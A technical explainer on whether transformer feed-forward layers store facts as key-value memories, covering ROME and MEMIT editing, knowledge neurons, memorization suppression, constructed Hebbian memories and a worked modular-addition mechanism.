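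Among 100 such changes examined in the last layer, the new word was related to the old one in 34 cases, as when "gastric" became "stomach", and unrelated in the other 66, as when "people" became "same".

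## Can single entries be read, changed and removed?

If one association can be changed without affecting the others, that is the strongest practical argument that the word "memory" adds something to the key-value formula. Several groups have tested this by changing the weights of trained models. In a typical test, the edited model should place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle and still give the right city for other landmarks.

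### How ROME inserts an association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. Before building it, the researchers looked for where a model recalls facts, using a procedure called causal tracing. They ran each prompt normally and recorded the internal vectors, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's starting vectors. In a third run they kept the noise but put some of the recorded vectors back. If the correct answer returned, those vectors carried information that the model needed.

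"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already knew. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name, raised it to 15.0%. Restoring attention outputs at the same token had about a quarter of that effect. Restoring a single feed-forward layer's output did almost nothing, which suggests that recall builds up over several layers.

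ROME nevertheless changes only one layer, and within it only the second matrix, which it treats as a memory in its own right. A "key" here is the vector of all the hidden neurons' activations for some subject, and a "value" is the layer's whole output. So "key" does not mean a neuron's input weights, and a single key of this kind involves every neuron in the layer. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", and average the activations at the last token. Call the result k\*.
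2. Find the value. Use gradient descent to search for an output vector v\* that would make the model answer "Paris". A second term in the objective discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. No weights change in this step.
3. Write the pair. Change the matrix W so that it turns k\* into v\* and disturbs other pairs as little as possible.

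For the third step, let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training made W the matrix with the smallest squared error ‖WK − V‖², which implies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error while meeting the condition Ŵk\* = v\*. The condition adds one term, with a vector Λ still to be found:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for KKᵀ, gives

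Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*)

The added matrix is one column times one row, so it has rank one. Computing it doesn't require a list of the trained model's keys and values, which nobody has, because V has dropped out of the result and Meng and colleagues estimate C from activations on Wikipedia text. The formula therefore works without any information about what the layer stores, or whether it stores anything. We get the same Ŵ if we just ask for the smallest total change to the matrix's outputs on that sample of text.

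### A two-dimensional example

Suppose W turns (p, q) into (2p, q), and we want to change its output for the key (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The outputs for the two other keys in use, (1, 1) and (0, 1), should stay the same. The required change, v\* − Wk\*, is (−2, 2).

The simplest rank-one update ignores C and changes each key's output by (−2, 2) times the key's dot product with (1, 0). ROME's update uses C, the sum of kkᵀ over the three keys, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). This gives C⁻¹k\* = (⅔, −⅓). Dividing that vector by (C⁻¹k\*)·k\* = ⅔ gives (1, −½), which replaces (1, 0) in the dot product.

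| Key | Output before | After the update that ignores C | After ROME's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

ROME halves the disturbance to (1, 1), but it also disturbs (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key. The total squared disturbance to the two neighbours falls from 8 to 4. No update that changes this matrix's output for (1, 0) could leave both neighbours unchanged, because the output for (1, 1) is always the sum of the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). A real layer has thousands of hidden neurons, which gives it much more room to keep keys separate, but a language model also stores facts about a great many subjects.

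In the example, the edit changes both memory cells. The neurons' values, which are the columns of W, go from (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 2) and (1, 0). In a full-sized layer, ROME changes one association by adjusting nearly every neuron's value a little, each by some multiple of the same vector Λ.

### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it should also succeed when the prompt is rephrased. The model should still prefer the old answer for similar subjects where it is true. For example, after an edit that moves one thing out of Seattle, the model should still place other things there. The table covers 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, made one at a time.

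| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on the new statement, one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

All three methods do well in the first column, but only ROME also does well in the other two. Its edits affect other text about the subject. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, a mistake it had also made before the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared text samples and found ROME's more consistent with the inserted fact than those from the limited training, but somewhat less fluent.

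ROME inserts one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It spreads each change over several layers, from 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and minimises the error on old and new pairs together instead of requiring every new pair to fit exactly. With K₁ for the new keys, R for the errors W makes on the new pairs and C₀ for a weighted version of C, the change to a layer's matrix is

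Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

After MEMIT made 10,000 simultaneous edits with true facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and 89.7% of the rephrased ones. When ROME made the same edits one after another, accuracy was 21.0% and 19.6%. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6% with MEMIT and to 0.9% with ROME. The small drop with MEMIT is weak evidence that other facts stayed intact, because damage is most likely among subjects similar to the edited ones, which these questions didn't test.

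Keeping a model up to date would require editing it repeatedly as facts changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tests repeated editing by applying MEMIT edits from a set of 2,000 to GPT-J, one after another. The model got steadily worse at recalling facts about subjects similar to the edited ones, as it did under ROME, but with MEMIT the gradual decline lasted much longer before the model broke down.

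### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), by Damai Dai and colleagues, tests whether individual memory cells hold facts, which ROME doesn't do because it changes nearly all of them at once. The method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal level and scores the neuron by the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer. It keeps neurons that score highly across many prompts for the same fact, adjusting the threshold until between two and five remain. Turning these "knowledge neurons" off made the correct answer less likely and left other words largely unaffected.

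Changing the answer was harder. When Meng and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the original in 28.7% of cases, only slightly above the 22.2% without an edit. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites success rates from 1.7% to 47.9% for two other models on two datasets.

Niu and colleagues also ran the search on grammar, using the language model BERT. They found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Turning the plural neuron off made "several", "both" and other plural words less likely. But it also affected "scattered", which is more common before plural nouns but can precede singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". The model's actual choices hardly changed, and in the most affected grammar test its accuracy fell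 only from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, which they don't count as knowledge.

Their result shows that a small, targeted effect is not enough to identify a stored fact, because "plural" is a macrofeature that many inputs share. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Knowledge Localization* that it may be too rigid to assume a fact sits in a few neurons.

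### Does the edit have to go where the fact is?

If a model stores a fact in particular layers, edits to those layers should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. They used causal tracing to measure how much each layer mattered for each fact, then made ROME edits at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

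On average, edits got more than 96% of the way to full success in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held for other measures and editing methods, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

In ROME's defense, the original paper had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, edits should work in many places. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model builds up in others. They also accept that tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject as important, and that ROME works better on average at that token. They see tracing as a way to find where information passes through the model and editing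 as a way to find where a change would take effect.

This is a reasonable defence of both methods, but it weakens the argument from editing. Meng and colleagues used successful edits to confirm that the middle layers store facts. If an edit to one layer can override a fact stored in another, we can't infer from a successful edit where the fact was stored.

Evidence that doesn't depend on editing also shows that feed-forward layers add information about the subject, whether or not they keep it as separate entries. *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), course notes from the laboratory of David Bau, one of ROME's designers, describes a 2023 experiment that switched off parts of a model across ten layers. A measure of how many of the subject's attributes appear in its internal vector fell by about 88% without the feed-forward parts and by less than 30% without attention.

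### Facts that follow from the edited one

Editing one fact in a model often fails to change related facts. For example, an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard should also change where he studied from Dublin to the Boston area. Niu and colleagues report an earlier evaluation in which editing methods passed about 90% of tests with rephrased prompts but only about 50% of tests of such implied changes. In their own tests, after the editing method ROME changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain".

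These failures are stronger evidence against saying that the edited model *knows* the new fact than against calling the layer a memory. Changing the director in a film database's entry for "Blade Runner" also leaves a separate list of Ridley Scott's films unchanged. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME's edits work in one direction and that reversing a statement takes a second edit. However, the same failures would occur if the edit only overrode the answer for one phrase and left the original information intact elsewhere, so these tests can't show whether the edit changed a stored entry.

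### Changing values to suppress memorised text

Language models sometimes recite passages from their training data, which can expose private or copyrighted text. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by changing individual values. They pick a few neurons that contribute strongly at some point in the passage, keep their keys the same and change each value so that it makes the next word in the passage less likely. A least-squares formula limits the change in the value's effect on other words. This is much closer to editing single memory cells than ROME is, and it worked better than turning off the same kind of neurons, which removes everything they contribute.

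Hakimi and colleagues found 6,831 passages that the model OLMo-7B seemed to have memorised, but it reproduced only 634 of them when given just their opening words. After their method made about five changes per passage, the model still reproduced 24.5% of the 634 in at least one of 21 attempts. REVS, an older method, made about 376 changes per passage and left 32.0%. When the model had a single attempt and always chose its most probable word, it reproduced 14.5% after their method and 12.6% after REVS, so the usual quick test would have favoured REVS. On three other models, REVS also did better in the 21-attempt test.

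The side effects mostly involved the affected words. General test scores changed by less than 0.4 percentage points, but the model lost 19.3% of its correct predictions of the same words in other texts. When the limit was raised from five changes per passage to 20, only 2.1% of passages came back, but the share of correct predictions lost rose to 53.3%. This looks more like suppressing words than deleting a passage, and Hakimi and colleagues don't claim to have removed the underlying information.

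Edits also interfered with one another as they accumulated. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16.6 before any edits. With up to five changes per passage, it rose by 1.3 after 50 passages and by an average of 52.9 after 100. That average covers three orders of the same 100 passages, and the increase ranged from 1.5 to 107.7 depending on the order, which would make no difference if the entries were independent.

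### What a successful edit shows

A rank-one update can make any linear map send any one nonzero input to any output we choose. The quarter-turn described earlier sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). Adding 2 to the lower left number of its matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 3) instead. The edit works at the chosen input, even though the matrix was computing a rotation and had no stored answer to replace. But it also makes the output wrong at every other point that isn't on the vertical axis. For example, (3, 2) now goes to (−2, 9) instead of (−2, 3).

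ROME's users rely on this generality. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to three kinds of matrix in Mamba, which is not a transformer. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgements in the editing software's default layer, without causal tracing.

A 100% success rate on the edited prompt therefore shows only that the layer's output can affect the answer. The results for rephrased prompts and similar subjects are more informative, because the algebra doesn't guarantee them. They show that GPT-2 XL's activations for "Space Needle" stay similar across sentences and differ enough from its activations for other landmarks that one update can target them. Training produced this property, which lets a whole pattern of activations serve as an address for a subject. Single neurons work much less well as addresses, judging by the weak results for knowledge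 neurons. ROME's ability to write a new answer at such an address doesn't show that the old answer was stored there, since edits also work in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

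## How do a layer that stores facts and a layer that computes differ?

Researchers have worked out in detail how two different feed-forward layers produce their outputs. A team at Stanford University constructed weights that let a layer store any list of facts without training. Another team found that the feed-forward layer of a network that had learned to add numbers approximates an integral. The key-value description fits both layers exactly, and both use many cells for every answer, so neither property distinguishes the layer that stores facts from the one that computes.

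### A layer built to store facts

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, treat a fact as a pair of vectors, one for a subject such as France and one for an answer such as Paris. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a feed-forward layer. A Hebbian memory stores pairs of vectors by adding up their products in one matrix.) They call the two vectors the key and the value, but "subject" and "answer" are clearer here because "key" can also mean a neuron's input weights. The layer stores a fact if its output for the subject has a larger dot product with the right answer than with any other answer.

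The layer is a gated one without a separate nonlinear function, so a cell with the input weights a and g has the coefficient (a·x)(g·x) for the input x. The designer picks all the input weights at random and never changes them. Let h(x) be the list of all the cells' coefficients for x. The designer computes h(xᵢ) for every subject xᵢ and sets the output matrix to

B = y₁h(x₁)ᵀ + y₂h(x₂)ᵀ + … + y_F h(x_F)ᵀ

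where yᵢ is the answer for subject xᵢ and F is the number of facts. For any input x, the layer then returns

B·h(x) = Σᵢ (h(xᵢ)·h(x)) yᵢ

This is a sum of the stored answers, each weighted by how similar its subject is to the input. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a post about the paper, Garcia, Liu and colleagues describe the weighting as a soft lookup. With random input weights, the similarity is on average proportional to the square of the dot product xᵢ·x. Squaring helps because weak resemblances then count for very little. For example, a dot product of 0.1 becomes 0.01.

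A version with four cells and three facts is small enough to check by hand. The three countries have the one-hot vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each input weight is set to 1 or −1 at random, so the coefficients are also 1 or −1.

| Cell | Coefficient for France | For Japan | For Kenya | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Paris + Tokyo + Nairobi |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Paris − Tokyo + Nairobi |
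| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −Paris + Tokyo + Nairobi |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −Paris − Tokyo − Nairobi |

For France, the output is the values of cells 1 and 2 minus those of cells 3 and 4, which comes to 4·Paris + 0·Tokyo + 2·Nairobi. Japan gives 4·Tokyo + 2·Nairobi, and Kenya gives 2·Paris + 2·Tokyo + 4·Nairobi. In all three cases, the correct capital has the largest coefficient.

No single cell in this layer holds a fact, because every cell contributes to all three answers and each value is a mixture of all three capitals. Removing cell 1 lowers the right answer's score from 4 to 3 for every country, but all three answers stay right. The input weights were set at random before the facts were chosen, so the keys contain no information about France, Japan or Kenya. Although the layer was designed as a memory, labelling its cells one at a time would not reveal the facts it stores.

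### How many facts fit

In the example, a question about Kenya also brings back 2 units each of Paris and Tokyo. This cross-talk increases with the number of facts, but slowly, because random errors partly cancel. For subject and answer vectors that point in random directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every other answer by at least

1 − C·√(F log F / (m·d))

where m is the number of cells, d is the width of the vectors and C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the matching fact, and the rest is cross-talk. To keep the result above zero, m·d has to grow in proportion to F log F, and so does the number of weights.

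No method could use far fewer weights than this construction. A list of 1,000 facts with 1,000 possible answers takes about 10 bits per fact, or 10,000 bits, and a list of 2,000 facts with 2,000 possible answers takes about 22,000. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights needed for F facts must also grow like F log F. The construction meets this limit in number of weights, but when each weight has limited precision, it needs an extra logarithmic factor in total bits. An ordinary layer with one cell per fact uses 2d weights for each fact, which is 1,024 in the 2017 translation model. The construction's weights per fact grow like log F, and the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is about 17.

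The proof shows one way a layer could store facts efficiently, but it doesn't show how trained layers store them. Even the most efficient version of the construction, which chooses its input weights by least squares instead of at random, needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer that learned the same facts by gradient descent. Training must therefore find a more efficient arrangement. Garcia and colleagues also worked with single-layer transformers, not pretrained language models.

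Storing a fact in a layer isn't enough to make it usable by the whole transformer. In one experiment, researchers put a trained fact-storing layer into a small transformer and surrounded each subject with meaningless tokens. Attention then gave the layer a slightly wrong subject vector. When given the exact vector for each subject, the layer always answered correctly as soon as the right answer's margin over the other answers was positive, but the whole transformer became accurate only when that margin was well above zero.

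### Rewriting |x| as a memory of two examples

The paper's title makes a broader claim, that feed-forward layers in general are Hebbian memories. Garcia and colleagues prove it by taking any layer, running it on a set of examples and treating the layer's own outputs as the stored answers. With Σ̂ as the average of h(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)ᵀ over the examples, they define the similarity between an example and a new input as

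K(xᵢ, x) = h(xᵢ)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ h(x)

Whenever Σ̂ has an inverse, the average of the stored outputs, each weighted by this similarity, equals the layer's output for every x. This is because the stored outputs contribute a factor Σ̂ that cancels Σ̂⁻¹.

The two-cell layer for |x| meets this condition with just two examples, 2 and −1, whose outputs are 2 and 1. Its coefficients for them are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so Σ̂ has 2 and ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The similarities to a new input x come out as ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(−x), and the memory returns

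½·(2·ReLU(x) + 1·2·ReLU(−x)) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

A memory of two examples thus gives the absolute value of any real number. The examples 7 and −300 would work equally well, even if the layer was never trained on them. So the theorem is another way to rewrite any layer, whether it stores facts or computes. The construction is more informative because it starts with a list of arbitrary facts and stores them in the weights.

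### Storing facts with inactive neurons

A hand-coded network from July 2026 stores facts differently, by switching neurons off. Each fact pairs two input tokens with a random label, so there is no rule to find. Each label has a group of neurons, with some overlap between groups, and the input weights keep the whole group inactive on that label's facts. Each neuron has a negative output weight to the labels whose groups it belongs to, so the right label scores exactly zero, while a wrong label's score drops with every active neuron in its group. ReLU suits this scheme because it outputs exactly zero for every negative input.

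At 90% accuracy, a trained network of the same size holds about 9.7 times as many facts as this one. Setting the output weights by gradient descent reduces the gap to about 3.5 times. The designers invite others to write better weights without gradient descent. Networks trained on the same task seem to mark facts with active neurons, so they probably don't use the hand-coded scheme. But the scheme does prove that a memory can recognise an input by the keys that don't match.

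### Looking for the memory in a trained model

In the athlete study, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find such a mechanism in a real language model. They gave the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes with two-token names, they narrowed the recall of the sport down to five feed-forward layers, which together have about 50,000 neurons. On a filtered set of names, these layers alone were enough to get the sport right 86% of the time.

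The layers receive the vector for the first name added to the vector for the surname, and no linear function can sort such sums correctly. If f is linear, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

A linear detector that responds to both real basketball players must therefore also respond to at least one of the invented names. A single ReLU neuron can avoid this error for one athlete. It adds 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", then subtracts 1, so it is active only when both names are present.

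The team first considered whether the layers consist of many such neurons, each covering several athletes, with the errors cancelling out. That would be fairly close to a key-value memory in the neuron-by-neuron sense. In that case the five layers should work independently, but accuracy dropped when the researchers cut the connections between them. One group of neurons should also supply every fact the model has stored about an athlete. But when the team measured how much each neuron mattered for nine facts about Michael Jordan, they found almost no correlation between facts, except between two that were both years. For a typical athlete, only about 23% of the response to the particular combination of names came from neurons that combined the names themselves. The other neurons mostly passed on combinations from earlier layers.

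The researchers then tested a two-stage scheme in which early layers scramble each full name into a code unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later layers look up the code. In its pure form, the scheme predicts that nobody can read the sport from the early layers. But a simple classifier could read it, with accuracy that rose gradually apart from a clear jump between layers 4 and 5. The early layers did partly break the additive structure of the names, and the researchers consider a mixed version of the scheme plausible but very hard to disprove.

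One neuron in layer 5 looked like a labelled entry. It was more active for baseball players than for others, and fixing it at its average activation raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But in Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in the heading "External links". The researchers think they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the mechanism. We would expect that failure if the layers resembled the Stanford memory, with each fact spread over cells that mean nothing individually, but also if they used a mechanism nobody has thought of yet.

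### A layer that adds numbers modulo 59

Yip and colleagues had more success with a layer that computes. Their main network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. The network has a single transformer layer whose attention always weights the two numbers equally, so only the feed-forward layer, which has 512 ReLU neurons, can do the nonlinear computation.

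The network represents each number as an angle. At frequency 12, for example, each step of 1 moves 12/59 of the way around a circle. After 59 steps, the angle has made exactly 12 full turns and is back where it started, which is just how addition modulo 59 behaves. Let k = 2π·12/59, so that the number a has the angle ka. Averaging the points for a and b gives

cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos s, sin s), with s = k(a + b)/2

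The point on the circle now has half the angle of the sum. The right answer c has the angle kc = k(a + b) = 2s, apart from full turns, so the feed-forward layer needs to double the angle. Earlier researchers had established that it does, but only by running it on every input, and Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer does the doubling.

Each cell has its own angle φ. Leaving aside the cell's overall strength, its key is (cos φ, −sin φ), whose dot product with (cos s, sin s) is cos(s + φ). The cell's coefficient is therefore ReLU[cos(s + φ)]. Its value gives each possible answer c the score cos(kc + 2φ). In every cell, the angle in the value is twice the angle in the key.

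If the cells' angles cover the whole circle, adding up their contributions approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ

over a full turn. To evaluate it, let u = s + φ. ReLU removes everything except the half-turn where cos u is positive, and kc + 2φ becomes (kc − 2s) + 2u. Expanding the second cosine gives

cos(kc − 2s) ∫ cos u cos 2u du − sin(kc − 2s) ∫ cos u sin 2u du

with u running from −π/2 to π/2. The second integral is zero because its positive and negative halves cancel. In the first, cos u cos 2u equals ½(cos u + cos 3u), which integrates to ½(2 − ⅔) = ⅔. Therefore

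∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − kc) = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

This score is highest when c is the sum of a and b modulo 59. When the factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative, it turns the input halfway around the circle. This doesn't change which c scores highest, because half a turn in s is a full turn in 2s.

### The sum with sixteen cells

Sixteen cells with evenly spaced angles already come close to the integral. Each of them contributes a rectangle with a width of 2π/16, or about 0.393, and a height equal to its coefficient times its score for the answer in question. Take a = 20 and b = 39, which add up to 59, so the right answer is 0. Then s is exactly six full turns, which is the same as zero. These are the heights for the answer 0:

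| Cell angle φ | Coefficient | Score for the answer 0 | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22.5° and −22.5° | 0.924 | 0.707 | 0.653 each |
| 45° and −45° | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| 67.5° and −67.5° | 0.383 | −0.707 | −0.271 each |
| The other nine cells | 0 | Varies | 0 |

The heights add up to 1.765. Multiplying this by the width gives 0.693, while the exact integral is 0.667. The answer 1 gets a score of only 0.200.

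However, the answer 5 scores 0.689, almost as much as the right answer, because five steps at frequency 12 make just over one full turn. At frequency 18, five steps end almost opposite the starting point, so cells with that frequency give 5 a strongly negative score. The main network uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and only the right answer scores well at all four.

No cell in this layer stores the fact that 20 + 39 gives 0. The cell at 67.5° contributes negatively to the right answer, and the sum comes out right only when that contribution is included.

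### How well the trained network fits the integral

Training produced weights that follow this pattern closely. For most neurons in the main network, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input to ReLU and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights. For frequency 12, Yip and colleagues found that doubling the input angle accounted for over 99% of the variation in the output angle. The sums over the trained cells differed from the integrals by 3% to 5% of their average size. The researchers also proved an upper limit on this error without running every input, but that limit, 48% to 70%, was much higher than the measured error.

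They describe the cells' angles as roughly uniform, which is true only in a loose sense. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring angles averaged 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Points placed at random around a circle also have gaps whose standard deviation is about equal to their average, so the cells cover the circle but don't form a regular grid like the sixteen in the example.

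The integral also explains only part of the computation. The factor cos(k(a − b)/2) makes some sums much harder than others. At frequency 12, if a and b differ by 27, the signal falls below 3% of its full strength. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also carry a weaker component at twice their main frequency, which strengthens the right answer in exactly these cases. A formula without the factor therefore fits the network's final scores better than one with it (R² of 0.98 against 0.86).

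To test whether the main network was typical, Yip and colleagues trained 150 more from different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron, except those whose largest component was a constant. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons had mismatched frequencies. In 78 of the 100 networks in the first group, the doubling rule accounted for over 90% of the variation at every main frequency. The mechanism is therefore common, but a sizeable minority of networks only partly follow it.

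### What separates storing from computing

Several obvious measures don't distinguish these two layers. Neither has one cell per answer, since almost every cell in the Stanford layer and roughly half the cells in the addition layer contribute to each answer. Both layers also depend on unwanted signals cancelling out. In the Stanford layer these are cross-talk, and in the addition layer they are unwanted parts of the waves.

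A layer that stores facts and a layer that computes differ in how they handle new inputs. Suppose we give the four-cell memory a fourth country, Peru, whose coefficients happen to be 1 in all four cells. The output is 2·Nairobi, which is wrong and half as strong as the answer for Kenya. With other random weights, the output might have been another capital or nothing. The memory can't output Lima, because no stored fact contains it.

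After training on 80% of the pairs, the addition network gave the right answer for all 3,481 possible pairs, including the roughly 700 it had not seen. Because the network gives both numbers equal weight, 20 + 39 and 39 + 20 are the same input to it, and most of those 700 pairs had appeared in training in reverse order. With a random split, we would expect only about 150 pairs to be new in both orders. A lookup table would have no entry for those, and random guessing would get only two or three right.

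A table of all 3,481 sums needs about 20,500 bits, and the feed-forward layer has 131,072 weights, so a lack of space probably isn't why the network learned a rule.

The layers also differ in how regular their cells are. In the addition layer, we can predict a cell's output weights from its input weights by doubling an angle, without a list of sums. In the memory, the output weights also depend on the input weights, but we need the facts to work them out. If someone shuffled the capitals among the countries and rebuilt the memory, its output weights would look just as disorderly as before. No layer that followed the doubling rule could produce shuffled answers to the sums.

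This regularity allows a shorter description. Describing the addition layer cell by cell takes 59 numbers for each cell's responses to the possible inputs and another 59 for the scores it gives the possible answers, or about 60,000 in total. Describing each cell by a frequency, an angle and a strength takes about 1,500 numbers and gives nearly the same result, and the integral describes all the cells of one frequency in a single formula. The method for building the Stanford memory is just as short, but it needs the whole list of arbitrary facts as input.

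| | Constructed memory | Addition layer |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | Random | Angles around a circle, in four frequencies |
| Output weights | Depend on the list of facts | Follow from the input weights |
| New inputs | No useful answer | Right answer |
| Shortest known description | The recipe and the whole list | One formula per frequency, plus small corrections |

Both layers are extreme cases, and a trained layer could store exceptions and apply rules with the same cells.

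### Separating the two in a large model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to tell memorisation from general skills in models too large to analyse by hand. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a particular direction.

They expected a direction that many inputs share to have noticeable curvature on average, because moving along it raises the loss on all of those inputs. A direction used for only one memorised passage strongly affects the loss on that passage but has no effect on the rest. Suppose a shared direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 inputs, while a specialised one has a curvature of 100 for one input and 0 for the other 999. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the specialised direction looks flatter.

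For a single weight matrix W, the researchers estimate this average from the vectors that enter the matrix and from the error's sensitivity to the vectors that leave it. The main directions of variation on the input side, v₁, v₂ and so on, have strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Those on the output side are u₁, u₂ and so on, with strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The matrix then splits into parts:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

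Each part has an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps parts in descending order of curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 on the output side and 4 and 1 on the input side give products of 12, 4, 3 and 1. If the chosen share is 60%, only the part with the product 12 remains.

The cleanest test used an image classifier, because the researchers could control what it had to memorise. They gave 10% of the training images random labels. Before they removed the flat directions, the classifier repeated the random label for 81.6% of those images. Afterwards it did so for 3.5%, and for 66.5% it gave the correct label, which it had never received for those images. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit evidently removed many of the memorised exceptions and kept the general rule.

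The researchers then edited three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They collected passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, could recite the next 48 word for word. On passages that they hadn't used to choose the settings, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of famous historical quotations, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An older method, which trains on examples of the text it should suppress, did about as well on the passages, but the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations.

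The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Curvature was also not essential for suppressing text, since a simpler edit that removes the weakest components of the matrices without using any data left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The advantage of curvature was clearer in the image classifier and in how neatly it ordered the directions. In one layer of the language model, the flattest half of the input directions was 23% more active on memorised text than on other text, while the most curved tenth was 26% more active on the other text.

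### Arithmetic and common facts

Merullo and colleagues next tested how much of its other abilities the edited language model kept.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

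In this order, the tasks seem to run from reasoning to memorisation, with factual recall in between. Surprisingly, the edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall, even though arithmetic has a general rule. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need directions that few other tasks use.

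The addition network shows why these possibilities are hard to tell apart by curvature. If a language model contained a mechanism like the one Yip and colleagues found, it would be useful for little besides sums. Its average curvature over ordinary text would be low, so the edit might remove it along with the memorised passages, even though the mechanism follows a rule and handles new inputs. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that flat directions might contain precise and sophisticated machinery.

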